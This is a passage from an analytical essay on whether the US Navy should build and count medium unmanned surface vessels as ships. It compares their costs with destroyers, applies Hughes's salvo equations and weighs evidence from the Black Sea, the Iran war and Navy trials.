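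Most of the money so far comes from a July 2025 law that included $2.1 billion for medium USVs. Gassler put total funding, including later budgets, at about $6.2 billion for about 70 vessels. Other accounts give different totals. Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026) reported a plan to buy 47 by 2031 and to have 72 in service in 2056. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Selects 7 Contenders for the MUSV Program* lists 36 vessels from the 2026 budget and 47 over the following five years, which add up to 83, although the article gives the total as 81. Defense One's figure of 47 therefore probably leaves out the vessels bought with 2026 money.

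### Comparing the price with a destroyer's

Clark's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* puts the price of a destroyer at $3 billion, enough to buy 120 vessels at the Defiant's price of $25 million each. With eight cells each, they would have 960 cells, ten times as many as a 96-cell destroyer. At the September order's price of $40 million each, the same money would buy 75 vessels with 600 cells in total. This is the most impressive calculation in favor of unmanned vessels, but it leaves out a lot.

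The $25 million figure excludes weapons and mission systems, while a destroyer's price includes its radars and launchers. A destroyer can also defend other ships against aircraft and missiles and hunt submarines, and its crew can repair damage. The cost of an unmanned vessel rises as more is included. The budget figures in Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific* come to $57 million each for the three vessels planned for 2027, and $66 million each for all 47.

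| Basis of the figure | Cost per vessel | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defiant, without weapons or mission systems | about $25 million | Horowitz |
| September 2026 order, average procurement cost | about $40 million | Ceder |
| Three vessels in the 2027 budget | $57 million | Army Recognition |
| 47 vessels through 2031 | $66 million | Army Recognition |
| About 70 vessels, including operating costs | about $89 million | Senate Armed Services Committee |
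| Crewed destroyer | about $3 billion | Clark |

The largest omission is how long the vessels last. The Navy assumes that each medium USV will serve for five years, while a destroyer serves for 35 or more. Spread over five years, $89 million is about $18 million a year, or $2.2 million for each of eight missile cells. The destroyer's purchase price, spread over 35 years and 96 cells, is roughly $0.9 million per cell a year. Its crew, fuel and maintenance would add a great deal, perhaps doubling that figure. Even then, the USV's tenfold advantage disappears, although a vessel with 16 cells would compare better. Gassler and Trinque said that the five-year assumption may change, and a longer life would considerably reduce the USV's yearly cost per cell.

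How much this matters depends on when one expects a war. If the Navy needs missile launchers within five years and expects to lose many of them, purchase price is the right comparison, and unmanned vessels look very cheap. They look much less cheap for a fleet that has to keep the peace for decades. Tangredi's distinction between preparing for 2027 and for 2049 applies here too.

### What the vessels would be for

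Advocates disagree about the role of unmanned vessels. The hybrid fleet comes closest to simply adding them to the total. Galdorisi (2026), in *Implications for Industry*, describes it as a navy of 350 crewed ships and 150 unmanned surface vessels, but doesn't explain why 150 would be the right number. Gilday introduced the concept when he led the Navy. Galdorisi, who edited *AI at War* with Tangredi, lists it as one of four fleet designs that have support within the Navy. The others are a fleet of 381 crewed ships with some unmanned vessels, a "hedge fleet", and President Trump's "golden fleet", which adds battleships and frigates. He argues that manufacturers should prepare to build unmanned vessels because all four designs include them.

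Galdorisi also says Gilday's successors endorsed the hybrid fleet. Caudle, the current Chief of Naval Operations, had disowned the term a month earlier. In CSIS's *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026), he says the term made him picture a pie chart split into crewed and unmanned slices, which he considers unsophisticated. He would rather attach unmanned systems to crewed forces to solve particular problems, and he credits Clark's work on hedge forces.

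Clark, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the Navy cannot afford a fleet big enough for every possible war. He would size the main fleet for most situations and build specialized hedge forces for the remaining five percent, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The hedge forces would consist mostly of unmanned systems based at allied facilities near the expected fight. Basing them there would reduce the problem of distance that Tangredi raised against Replicator, if allies agree and the bases survive. In a Taiwan invasion, small attack boats, undersea vehicles and drones would slow the invasion fleet while submarines and unmanned missile vessels attacked it from farther away.

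Clark thinks the Navy could buy fewer crewed ships and aircraft, or delay their replacements, if hedge forces can do part of the work. Some of the unmanned vessels would then replace crewed ships instead of adding to them, a drawback that Horowitz does not emphasize in his own proposal.

His wargames and models also cast some doubt on the Defiant. They suggest that an unmanned missile vessel should carry 16 to 32 weapons. A vessel with more is easier to detect and worth several enemy salvos. One with fewer often can't beat a defended target alone and has to coordinate its attack with other vessels, which is difficult when communications are poor. By that standard, Horowitz's eight-cell vessel is too small and the Dauntless just reaches the minimum.

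Caudle's own reasoning is the furthest from Tangredi's. "I can't outbuild, certainly China," he told The Washington Times (2026), adding that trying to do so was not a viable strategy. He hopes to get more from about 300 ships by matching forces to problems, and to use large numbers of unmanned systems at choke points such as the Taiwan Strait until crewed ships can get into position. This is close to the belief in technological offsets that Tangredi attacks, though Caudle might reply that unmanned systems also add to the fleet's numbers. He also acknowledges practical difficulties. He told the CSIS audience that companies show him drawings of their systems already in the theater, but that "nobody tells me how to get it there" or how to sustain it afterwards.

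Wills, a naval analyst at the Center for Maritime Strategy, is the most cautious of the advocates. In *The Navy needs a high/low mix of manned and unmanned platforms*, he argues against John Ferrari, a retired Army general who had proposed a large shift to small unmanned ships and cheap drones. Wills replies that the Navy fights far from home and needs large ships to carry, supply and protect small ones. He thinks none of the Navy's unmanned systems could fully support operations without crewed warships.

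In *How to Build Back the Navy*, Wills bases his case for unmanned vessels on the work of Wayne Hughes, whose salvo equations also underlie part of Tangredi's argument. Hughes wanted many small missile ships because a single hit can disable a large warship's entire magazine. The Navy objected that it would take 12 crewed boats with eight missiles each to match one destroyer, and that their crews would need food, housing and bases abroad. Unmanned vessels remove much of that burden, though they still need maintenance and fuel. Wills suggests that a destroyer could control four of them with eight missiles each, which would add 32 missiles to its 96. This gain is smaller than the headline price comparison implies, but the vessels would not have to fight alone. Wills also admits that no navy has successfully tested small missile ships in combat as Hughes intended.

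The Navy's official position is closest to his. Horowitz wants unmanned vessels to be central to the fleet. In their written testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) instead compare them to the scouting force of cruisers and destroyers that the Navy created a century ago. Unmanned vessels would scout, screen, harass and wear down the enemy, while the main battle force "provides the mass to finish the job", so the mass would still come mainly from crewed ships.

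### Whether they count as ships

The Navy has used its battle force count since the early 1980s. The count broadly covers ships that can readily deploy overseas and contribute to combat capability there. The Navy secretary sets the detailed rules in an instruction, the Department of the Navy's *General Guidance for the Classification of Naval Vessels* (2016). The standards catalog GlobalSpec lists a newer edition from June 2022. In practice, the Navy has stated its goals for unmanned vessels separately from its battle force goal. A Congressional Budget Office statement to the House Armed Services Committee (2025) gave the target as 381 battle force ships and 134 unmanned surface and undersea vessels.

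Horowitz wants the Navy to count medium unmanned surface vessels as surface ships if they can launch weapons or conduct surveillance, because they could perform several missions and fire up to 16 missiles. He notes that the Navy would have to change its guidance to allow this. Large unmanned vessels also deserve serious attention because, according to the Congressional Research Service, they leave directly from a pier to do work that might otherwise need a crewed ship, while smaller ones depend on a crewed ship to carry them. But one vessel with eight missiles and a five-year life would then count as much as a destroyer, which is a more extreme form of the problem with Tangredi's hull counts.

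The May 2026 shipbuilding plan partly matches Horowitz's proposal. It projects 450 vessels by 2031: 299 warships, 68 auxiliary ships and 83 unmanned vessels. Maritime Reporter (2026) notes that this is the first time the Navy has explicitly included auxiliaries and qualifying unmanned vessels in its naval combat power. But the plan calls the total a "naval inventory" and counts the battle force separately. The passages quoted in NTD's *US Navy Plans Over 450 Vessels by Early 2030s, First Nuclear-Powered Battleship* give 291 battle force ships, against the 355 required by law. The 450 total is therefore not comparable with either number.

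If the rule changed to count all 83 unmanned vessels along with the 299 warships, the fleet would total 382 on paper, enough to pass both the legal requirement and the Navy's earlier goal of 381 without adding a crewed ship.

Kaine told the April hearing that most senators cared more about the fleet's capacity and lethality than about the number of ships. He asked for a measure that could cover both a carrier with a 50-year life and an unmanned vessel with a five-year one. Trinque said the Navy was working on a new metric for combat power, "and we are struggling with that". Kaine warned that without one, he would keep asking for more ships built in Virginia and his colleague for more built in Connecticut.

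## Whether an unmanned vessel can do the work of a ship

The Navy can't fairly count unmanned vessels toward the size of its fleet until it knows what they can do in a fight. Tangredi and the advocates of unmanned fleets disagree about whether a cheap unmanned vessel has enough firepower, survives long enough to use it, and can cross an ocean without breaking down. They also disagree about how quickly shipyards could replace one.

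### Hughes's salvo equations

Wayne Hughes, whose work both sides use, taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, imagined two forces, A and B, that each fire one salvo at the other. All the ships within a force are alike. The losses of side B are then:

> Ships lost by B = (missiles per A ship × A ships − missiles stopped per B ship × B ships) ÷ hits needed to disable a B ship

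Swapping the letters gives A's losses. Only well-aimed missiles count. A "lost" ship is one that can no longer fight, and sinking it would take two to four times as much ordnance.

Suppose ten ships that fire two missiles each meet five ships that fire four each, so both sides fire 20 missiles. Every ship can stop one missile, and two hits disable it. The ten ships stop ten missiles, and the other ten disable five ships. The five ships stop only five, and the 15 that get through are more than the ten needed to disable them all. The larger fleet wins with half its ships left because its extra ships could stop more missiles and absorb more hits.

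To match the larger force, each of the five ships would have to be twice as good in every respect, firing four missiles, stopping two and surviving until the fourth hit. Hughes concluded that numbers are the most consistently useful advantage a force can have, and repeated this in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). Davis writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) that Hughes had set out to argue for fewer and more capable ships. Hughes's conclusion is probably the best theoretical support for Tangredi's position.

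But the extra ships in that example were as tough as the enemy's. Suppose instead that 20 unmanned vessels with no defenses meet ten of those ships, each of which fires two missiles, stops one and takes two hits to disable. Each unmanned vessel fires one missile and is disabled by one hit. The ships' 20 missiles disable all 20 vessels, which disable five ships in return. If each vessel fires two missiles instead, 30 of the 40 get through and both sides are completely disabled.

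| Invented exchange | First side loses | Second side loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ships against five with twice the missiles | 5 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Ten ships against five that are twice as good in every respect | 5 of 10 | 2.5 of 5 |
| 20 unmanned vessels with one missile each against ten ships | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 20 unmanned vessels with two missiles each against ten ships | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

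The number of well-aimed missiles needed to disable the whole force is a better guide to these results than the number of hulls. It equals the missiles each hull can stop plus the hits it can take, multiplied by the number of hulls. That comes to 30 for the ten ships and 20 for the 20 unmanned vessels. The damage the unmanned vessels do depends on their total of 40 missiles, which one large ship could also fire. Spreading the missiles over 20 hulls helps because the enemy has to find and hit every hull.

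Hughes meant his comparisons for forces of equal cost, so the third exchange is less of a defeat for the unmanned fleet than it looks. At about $40 million each, 20 unmanned vessels would cost $800 million without weapons, while five destroyers cost about $15 billion. Many admirals would accept that trade, especially as no sailors would die on the unmanned side, but they would still need something else to fight the five surviving ships.

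Timing matters even more. If the vessels with two missiles each fire first, they disable all ten ships without loss, but if the ships fire first, the vessels never launch. Hughes calls such a contest unstable and attributes this to forces with a lot of firepower and little ability to take hits. An undefended vessel with eight missiles, like the one Horowitz proposes, is an extreme case, and a fleet of them would depend heavily on finding the enemy first.

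Hughes's report also contains some evidence for small ships. Research he summarizes on past warship damage found that large ships took more ordnance to disable than small ones, but far less than in proportion to their size. Another study he cites found that a single frigate or destroyer on escort duty was at risk from a modest number of small attack craft unless it found them first and struck effectively.

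The basic equations leave out missile range and how well each side can find the other. Hughes thought both were crucial, and a fuller version of his model reduces each side's firepower and defenses for poor scouting and training. The basic version also ignores chance, which *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong 2005) later added. Tests of the approach gave mixed results. One of the studies Hughes summarizes found that simple models could reproduce 14 battles of the two world wars, but only with inputs that nobody could have known beforehand. More importantly for unmanned vessels, the equations don't represent breakdowns, fuel or jammed communications.

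### The Black Sea campaign

Ukraine has fought Russia's Black Sea Fleet with hardly any navy of its own. In *Tactical Fruit Flies and a Strategic Petri Dish*, Caverley and Petersen (2025) count two dozen Russian vessels out of commission, including two successive flagships and a submarine. Russia could no longer make much use of Sevastopol, its main base in Crimea, or threaten a landing. Merchant traffic to Ukrainian ports was growing.

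Sea drones did much of this. The best known is the Magura V5, a fast explosive boat that operators steer remotely. Ukraine announced it in November 2022, and it sank its first ship about a year later. On February 1, 2024, Maguras sank the missile boat Ivanovets, in the attack that led Tangredi to compare them to cruise missiles. They sank the landing ship Caesar Kunikov two weeks later and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov on March 5. Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy* (2026) reports that Russia lost at least eight warships to this kind of attack in 2023 and 2024.

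A boat of this kind counts as a missile in Hughes's equation because it attacks once and does not come back, so Tangredi's comparison was a good one. Ukraine has also used sea drones as launchers, which is closer to the work of a ship. In May 2025 its military intelligence service said that a missile from a Magura had shot down a Russian Su-30 fighter.

The drones also had a lot of help. Missiles fired from shore sank the cruiser Moskva in 2022, made a landing at Odesa impossible and kept Russian ships away from the waters where the drones operated. Caverley and Petersen think this missile threat was the foundation of Ukraine's success. Turkey's control of the straits limited Russian reinforcements, the Starlink satellite network gave the drones reliable communications, and the Black Sea is fairly calm. Russia was also slow to adapt. Wills agrees that it responded badly and expects American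 and allied navies to avoid the same fate if they keep improving their defenses.

Accounts differ on how much Ukraine won at sea. Rear Admiral Trinque told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Ukrainians had exercised "sea control without a navy" in a limited theater. Caverley and Petersen think neither side controls the western Black Sea, because each can threaten the other's ships there. They think trade continued partly because Ukraine paid to insure merchant ships and Russia mostly refrained from attacking them at sea. Russia could also hold its surface ships back because it could still launch long-range missiles at Ukraine. Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy officers warn NATO navies are struggling* (2026) reported in June that the war at sea had entered "a new and more dangerous phase".

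### Does it refute Tangredi's rule?

Tangredi judges victory by a side's objectives, and the war had not ended when Navy Lookout wrote, so strictly speaking it could not yet be added to his 28 wars. The fight at sea alone is harder for him to explain, because Ukraine had far fewer ships and got much more of what it wanted. It kept Odesa and reopened its trade, while Russia gave up its landing and, at least for a time, its blockade.

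Tangredi could argue that Ukraine did not win with a fleet, since it did so much of the fighting with missiles launched from land. That would be a better defense than treating the case as another exception for superior technology, because his three exceptions all involved a wide technological gap, and Russia builds modern missiles, warships and drones. The argument would save his rule, but it would also mean that fleet size may not decide a war fought close to a hostile coast, as a war over Taiwan would be.

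Another possible defense is that Tangredi's term "mass" includes weapons, and Ukraine built a great many. Boats costing about $250,000 each would then count as mass, which is close to what Hicks claimed for Replicator. The campaign fits Tangredi's second essay better than his first, because a large supply of ordnance, much of it based on land, drove back a bigger fleet.

### Why the Pacific may be different

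In April 2026 Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, who directs the Navy's assessment division, praised Ukraine's methods but said they suited a "very constrained sea". As Breaking Defense's *Not one-drone-fits-all* explains, Ukraine could hide small boats in buildings along the coast and send them to attack nearby bases. A vessel crossing the Pacific has no such cover and might be watched the whole way.

An unmanned vessel that travels with a carrier group needs long range, 30 days of endurance and enough speed to keep up with ships that can exceed 35 miles per hour. It is also supposed to be cheap. Sasse called these requirements "violently opposed" and said a vessel that meets them starts to look like a frigate or destroyer, according to Defense One. Caverley and Petersen see a similar tradeoff in Ukraine's boats. The Magura gives up explosive power for speed, and the Sea Baby does the reverse. They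 estimate that a boat with both would cost much more than twice as much, and they expect more advanced unmanned vessels to end up resembling either ships or missiles.

Advocates reply that a Pacific war would not be fought only in the open ocean. Rear Admiral Michael Mattis, who ran the Navy's Black Sea research effort, told Stars and Stripes (2025) that its lessons could apply to the island waters near Japan, Taiwan and the northern Philippines. The US Marine Corps has tested explosive boats in the Philippines for defending such waters, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026). Even Caverley and Petersen accept that drones could favor the defender in small, enclosed waters, and they think American plans for the Taiwan Strait almost certainly draw on lessons from the Black Sea.

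For longer distances, the Navy's answer is larger vessels with interchangeable equipment. Trinque told the same April conference that the Navy would keep its big warships and add unmanned vessels, because an all-destroyer fleet is the most expensive way to solve every problem. Larger vessels don't fully answer Sasse, since they are still visible and cost more. But Sasse's requirements are for a carrier escort, and Clark's hedge forces would need less speed and range because they would be based near the expected fight.

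The comparison with Ukraine can also mislead Americans about which side their navy resembles. Caverley and Petersen suggest that the US Navy has more in common with Russia's fleet, because it too would depend on forward bases within reach of enemy missiles. But a Chinese invasion fleet off Taiwan would also be within reach of enemy missiles. The fighting in the Black Sea shows the danger to any navy that has to operate near a well-armed coast, whether or not it has more ships.

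The torpedo boat of the late nineteenth century is a precedent for the unmanned vessel. The Hoover Institution's *The Surface Fleet* describes how French strategists hoped that swarms of these cheap boats would cancel out Britain's larger fleet. Britain responded with fast ships to hunt them, the ancestors of today's destroyers, and battleships remained dominant for decades. A rich navy can adapt to a cheap new weapon if it has time. Russia had less than two years to adapt between the start of the war and the loss of the Ivanovets, and it used that time poorly.

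### Reliability

In August 2025, Reuters described two accidents that summer involving the Navy's small drone boats, in an article that also ran as Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). During a July test off California, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. One of the boats was built by Saronic and the other by BlackSea Technologies. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, whose captain had to be rescued from the water.

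A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. The Navy was attempting something harder than Ukraine, whose boats are mostly remote-controlled. It wanted swarms that could operate without human command, at up to a few million dollars a boat.

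Two accidents in testing are little evidence of how often such boats fail, and tests are meant to find faults. The accidents also involved speedboats, not the medium USVs that are supposed to carry missiles across an ocean. Saronic later won one of the September 2026 orders for those larger vessels. Still, the accidents support Tangredi's advice to prove a new kind of vessel before buying it in quantity.

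Breakdowns are another problem on longer voyages. Caverley and Petersen point out that mechanical failures become more likely in rough water and that nobody is aboard to notice or repair them. Engineers ashore may be able to fix some faults remotely, but the enemy can detect or attack the radio link. In Hughes's terms, a breakdown removes a vessel from the fight just as a missile hit does, without any effort by the enemy.

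### The war with Iran

The Navy first used some of these boats in a major conflict during the 2026 war with Iran. In April Trinque said the sea drones sent to the region were there to help American forces see what was happening around them, not to attack. By July they had done more. Naval News reported that a Corsair, a small boat made by Saronic, had rescued the two crew members of an Army Apache helicopter that went down over the Strait of Hormuz. Corsairs later made one-way attacks on an Iranian submarine.

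The rescue was useful work that would otherwise have put a crew at risk. The attack is weaker evidence, because the submarine was laid up and could not maneuver. Neither episode involved a medium USV or a fight with a capable fleet.

The war also showed that unmanned vessels could not do some of the work of crewed ships. The Navy was blockading Iran, and in April the destroyer USS Spruance intercepted a ship that tried to get through. "You need manned platforms for that," Trinque told the conference, according to Defense One. Clark has likewise written that sea drones are less useful for protecting shipping from pirates or stopping trafficking. A navy spends much of its time on such jobs, and 150 unmanned vessels would help with them less than 150 crewed ships would.

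American warships also faced many drones and missiles. Senator Kaine told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April that the Houthis, and later Iran and its allies, had attacked naval and merchant vessels dozens of times in three years, and praised the Navy's record in stopping the attacks. That record is some evidence that well-defended ships can cope better than Russia's did. It is weaker evidence about an unmanned vessel with no defenses, which would have to rely on other ships or on staying hidden.

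### Trials and deployments up to autumn 2026

The Navy has used drones against real warships, although empty ones. Around September 28, 2025, the littoral combat ship USS Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and one unmanned boat against the retired frigate Simpson in the Atlantic. They made three of the strikes that helped sink it, according to Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026). Staff ashore coordinated most of the attack. The exercise also had some ordinary problems. Commanders paused most drone flights for a few days over suspected radio interference, and the ship had no robotics specialist aboard.

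On July 17, 2026, Navy operators steered two explosive boats into the retired amphibious assault ship Peleliu off Hawaii during RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise. Several kinds of missile had already struck the ship. The trial showed that the Navy can now copy Ukraine's basic technique, but not whether the boats would have reached a moving ship that was shooting at them.

The deployment of Seahawk, a 145-ton medium USV, is more relevant to whether an unmanned vessel can do the work of a ship. In September, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (Seapower Magazine, 2026), a press release from the company behind Seahawk's autonomy software, announced that the vessel was operating with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group. In October, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, confirmed that this was the first time an unmanned vessel had deployed with a carrier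 group (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). Two weeks later, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported that the Navy's second-ranking officer had explained what medium USVs could add to the fleet.

This is progress on range, since Sasse had named travel with a carrier group as one of the hardest demands. Supporters want to move faster, and Servello (2026) argues in *The Navy Is Making Progress on Unmanned Vessels* that it is time to put the vessels to work. But one vessel sailing with a carrier group has help nearby. The advocates' plans require dozens of vessels to operate far apart and to keep working when an enemy jams their communications.

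### Replacing losses

The Navy can already replace small unmanned boats quickly, but no shipyard can replace a destroyer at a similar speed. Reuters reported that BlackSea was building dozens of the boats a month in 2025. Gassler told the Senate Armed Services Committee that after the war with Iran began, the Navy bought more vessels from two companies for operations there and in Latin America, and that some arrived within a week.

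The case for medium USVs still rests mostly on forecasts. Admiral Caudle called them "mass-producible" in written answers to senators, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Charting a Path for an Unmanned U.S. Navy Fleet*, but the Navy does not expect the first of its 30 until 2027. Trinque sees their short lives as another advantage, because the Navy can buy a better unmanned vessel when one becomes available, whereas a destroyer needs spare room for decades of new equipment.

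A replacement hull also needs new weapons. If an enemy disables an eight-missile vessel before it fires, the Navy loses the use of those eight missiles. In the hypothetical battle with two missiles per vessel, an enemy who fired first would deprive the Navy of 40 missiles, and Tangredi already considers the stock too small.
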